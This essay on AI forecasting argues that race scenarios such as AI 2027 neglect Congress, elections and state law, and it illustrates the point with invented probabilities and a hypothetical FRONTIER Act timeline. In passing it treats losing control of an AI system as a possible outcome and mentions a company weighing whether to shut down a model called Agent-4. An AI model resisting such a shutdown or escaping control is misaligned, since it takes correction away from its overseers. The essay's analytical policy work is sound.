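Forecasters who follow AI closely have tended to overestimate how much other people think about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The median respondent predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem in late 2025. In Gallup's polls, about 0.6% did.

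The same forecasters predicted several AI benchmarks almost exactly but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Some who forecast the most public concern expected job losses and safety worries to increase it. Their mistake may have been assuming voters would react to AI as quickly as businesses did.

*AI 2027* predicts that 20% of Americans will name AI as the country's top problem by October 2027, about 32 times the Gallup figure for late 2025. This could happen, because a shock such as the leak in the story can move opinion quickly. Opinion has also moved in the predicted direction. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had cooled toward AI after two years of improving attitudes, with the largest change among young adults. But disliking AI is very different from calling it the country's biggest problem, so forecasters should predict the two separately.

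### Why scenarios leave politics out

The reason Kokotajlo and colleagues give is that they expect Congress and the courts to be too slow and too poorly informed to matter. Four other explanations are plausible, though some have stronger evidence than others.

Expertise is the best documented of the possible reasons for this omission. The *AI 2027* team consists of a former OpenAI researcher, a leading forecaster, a former AI safety researcher who founded a policy group, a computer science student who had held an AI policy fellowship, and the blogger Scott Alexander. None of their biographies mentions studying elections or Congress. Dozens of experts on AI technology and governance were among those who commented on drafts. This doesn't prove that the team's backgrounds caused the omission, and some evidence points the other way. The forecaster, Eli Lifland, ranks first on the RAND Forecasting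 Initiative, where participants were asked about federal AI law.

Another possibility is that the scenarios' intended readers work in national security and care mostly about China. The evidence is against this for *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its top priority is being correct, followed by explaining its ideas to a wide audience, and that reaching particular powerful groups is "maybe third priority." For the other race scenarios, this explanation is conjecture.

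Kokotajlo and colleagues may also have feared seeming partisan, but this is conjecture too. A scenario about the 2028 election that named the candidates would annoy about half its readers, and the project says it talks with partisans on both sides. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, but they give no similar explanation for how they treat politicians.

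Finally, a contest between two countries is easier to write than one between dozens of officials. There is some evidence for part of this, since the project acknowledges that a scenario has to pick one path and that writing that something happens "with 38% probability" would be awkward. That explains why a scenario has few branches, but a single path could still include governors. Climate researchers have done something similar, and CFG, the Brussels think tank, cites the climate panel's scenarios as a reminder to consider how well different societies can govern themselves.

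### How much the omission could matter

A small example can show when leaving politics out makes a forecast wrong. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose a race scenario treats the United States as one actor, and that this requires three things to be true:

- Congress sets a single federal rule for frontier AI (probability 0.5).
- Nobody seriously disputes who won the 2028 presidential election (0.8).
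- Public backlash doesn't limit the computing power that companies can use (0.6).

If the three conditions are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. But they probably aren't independent. An angry public could push Congress to pass a federal rule and also stop data centers, which would make it less likely that the first and third conditions both hold. A popular president could make all three more likely.

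If the three conditions are not independent, the probability that all of them hold can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. It can't exceed 0.5 because the path needs a federal rule, which has a 0.5 chance. It can be 0 because the chances of failure (0.5, 0.2 and 0.4) add up to 1.1, so at least one condition could fail in every possible future.

The one-actor path has a probability of only 0.24, but a scenario without politics can still be useful if the other futures are similar to it. Suppose a forecaster wants to know the chance of a bad outcome, such as losing control of an AI system. If the chance is 30% on the one-actor path and 36% off it, the overall chance is 0.24 × 30% + 0.76 × 36%, or about 35%. A forecaster who ignored politics would say 30% and be wrong by about 5 percentage points. If the chance off the path is 60%, the overall chance is about 53%, and the error is about 23 points.

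In general, the error is the probability of leaving the path multiplied by the difference in risk. The table shows the error in percentage points.

| Probability of the one-actor path | Risk of 36% off the path | Risk of 60% off the path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (highest possible) | 3 | 15 |
| 0.24 (independent) | 5 | 23 |
| 0 (lowest possible) | 6 | 30 |

In this example, the difference in risk matters more than how the three conditions are related. The smallest error in the last column is more than twice the largest in the middle column. A critic of race scenarios therefore has to show that political division would change the outcome, not only that it is likely.

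Politics can be important even when leaving it out of a forecast causes only a small error. The 36% could be an average of futures in which state safety laws reduce the risk to 10% and futures in which a disputed election raises it to 62%. Ignoring politics would barely change the overall forecast, but it would hide the choices that matter most to a voter or a legislator.

Forecasters can estimate how much a political event would matter by making separate predictions for futures with and without it. In Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*, 12 forecasters predicted when AI would be able to develop AI software. They estimated July 2028 if the United States restricted computing power before 2026 and April 2027 if it didn't. There was no restriction, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast. The 15-month gap suggests that the forecasters thought politics could matter a lot, but 12 people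 is a small group. The gap may also be due to something other than the restriction, because a country that limits computing power has probably changed in other ways.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests testing a proposed policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone is following their own incentives. If no plausible story has a good ending, the policy probably needs to change. A plausible story with a good ending doesn't prove that the policy is good overall.

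The project gives the example of a law that makes AI companies pay for harm their models cause, which might have prevented some risky public releases in *AI 2027*. But the law wouldn't help OpenBrain decide whether to shut down Agent-4 inside the company while DeepCent is two months behind. In the project's own planned scenario, the United States and China agree to pause, but the project found that much of the technology for verifying a pause didn't exist. The writers therefore added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it.

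One reader objected that the test about incentives fails for leaders like Trump, whose tariffs and export controls don't seem to follow the interests of any nation or large group. The AI Futures Project answered that a plan can rely on a president acting against his incentives if its author explains why the president probably will. Another reader pointed out that every scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who can decide and who can overrule them. Writers can meet both objections more easily if they ask what each official wants rather than what the United States wants.

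The FRONTIER Act is a good law to test. This story is one invented path for it under divided government:

1. **Spring 2027.** Trahan reintroduces the bill with a federal floor, and the House passes it. In the new Senate, the 56 Democrats need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Most Republicans have little reason to help, because a floor leaves strict state laws in place.
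2. **December 2027.** Negotiators add a compromise to the annual defense bill. Democrats get audits and incident reports, and Republicans get a ceiling on state rules for three years. Trump signs it because he wants both preemption and the military funding.
3. **January 2028.** The ceiling already applies, but large developers have until at least December to publish their federal safety frameworks. California can no longer enforce its own requirement. The administration already has the preemption it wanted, so it has little reason to hurry the Commerce Department.
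4. **September 2028.** A company finds that its new model can help amateurs make biological weapons. The Commerce secretary could suspend the model for 45 days, but the White House worries about a stock market fall before the election and tells him to wait. House committees have subpoena power but don't know what to ask for.

One weak point in the story is the gap in step 3, which would last through most of an election year. Congress could close it by letting each state duty lapse only once its federal replacement is working. That would also give officials who want to displace California's law an incentive to get the federal system running.

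The secretary's silence in step 4 is harder to fix. Congress could require companies to send incident reports to both parties' leaders on the relevant committees as well as to the Commerce Department. It could also define an incident to include dangerous abilities found in testing. A Democratic House still couldn't suspend the model, but before the election it could publicize the decision not to suspend it.

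States might also try to use laws that aren't specifically about AI. A preemption law could exempt "generally applicable" state laws, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* warns that it is unclear exactly how a court would interpret that phrase. One difficult case is a 2024 law that bans copying an artist's voice by any technological means, which doesn't single out AI but was passed because of it. If a state sued the company under a law like this in September, the judge might take the rest of the campaign to decide whether the case could go ahead.

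A detailed story can seem more likely than it is, because people tend to overestimate the probability of events they can easily imagine. The AI Futures Project recommends testing a policy in several futures. For the FRONTIER Act, these should include one where Trump vetoes the bill and one where a hostile administration uses the suspension power to punish a critic.

### Signs to watch

A forecaster can decide in advance which events should change the forecast, even without being able to predict every senator's decision. These events are relevant to the three conditions in the probability example and to the scenario's prediction about voters.

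| Sign | When | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Republican senators who cosponsor a frontier AI bill | From January 2027 | Four or more would make a single federal rule much likelier |
| A court order blocking part of California's or New York's frontier law | 2027 | States would have less power even without a new federal law |
| A data center moratorium in Texas, and any state that copies it | From January 2027 | Backlash would be more likely to limit computing power |
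| Gallup's figure for people who name technology as the top problem | Monthly | A rise above 5% would make *AI 2027*'s 20% more plausible |
| Candidates who say in advance whether they will accept certified results | 2028 | Refusals in either party would make a disputed succession likelier |

Two forecasting questions about whether states can regulate AI could resolve differently because of their wording. One Manifold question resolves to yes only if a federal statute preempts California's SB 53 by November 2028, so an executive order or a court decision wouldn't count. Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation be in place* may count either one. If a court struck down most state AI laws, the first question could resolve to no and the second to yes.

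Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) asked whether a judge would block any part of SB 53. Forecasters could repeat the question for 2027. They could also estimate how much computing power American companies will have in 2029 with and without a Texas moratorium, which would give an early estimate of whether politics affects AI development.
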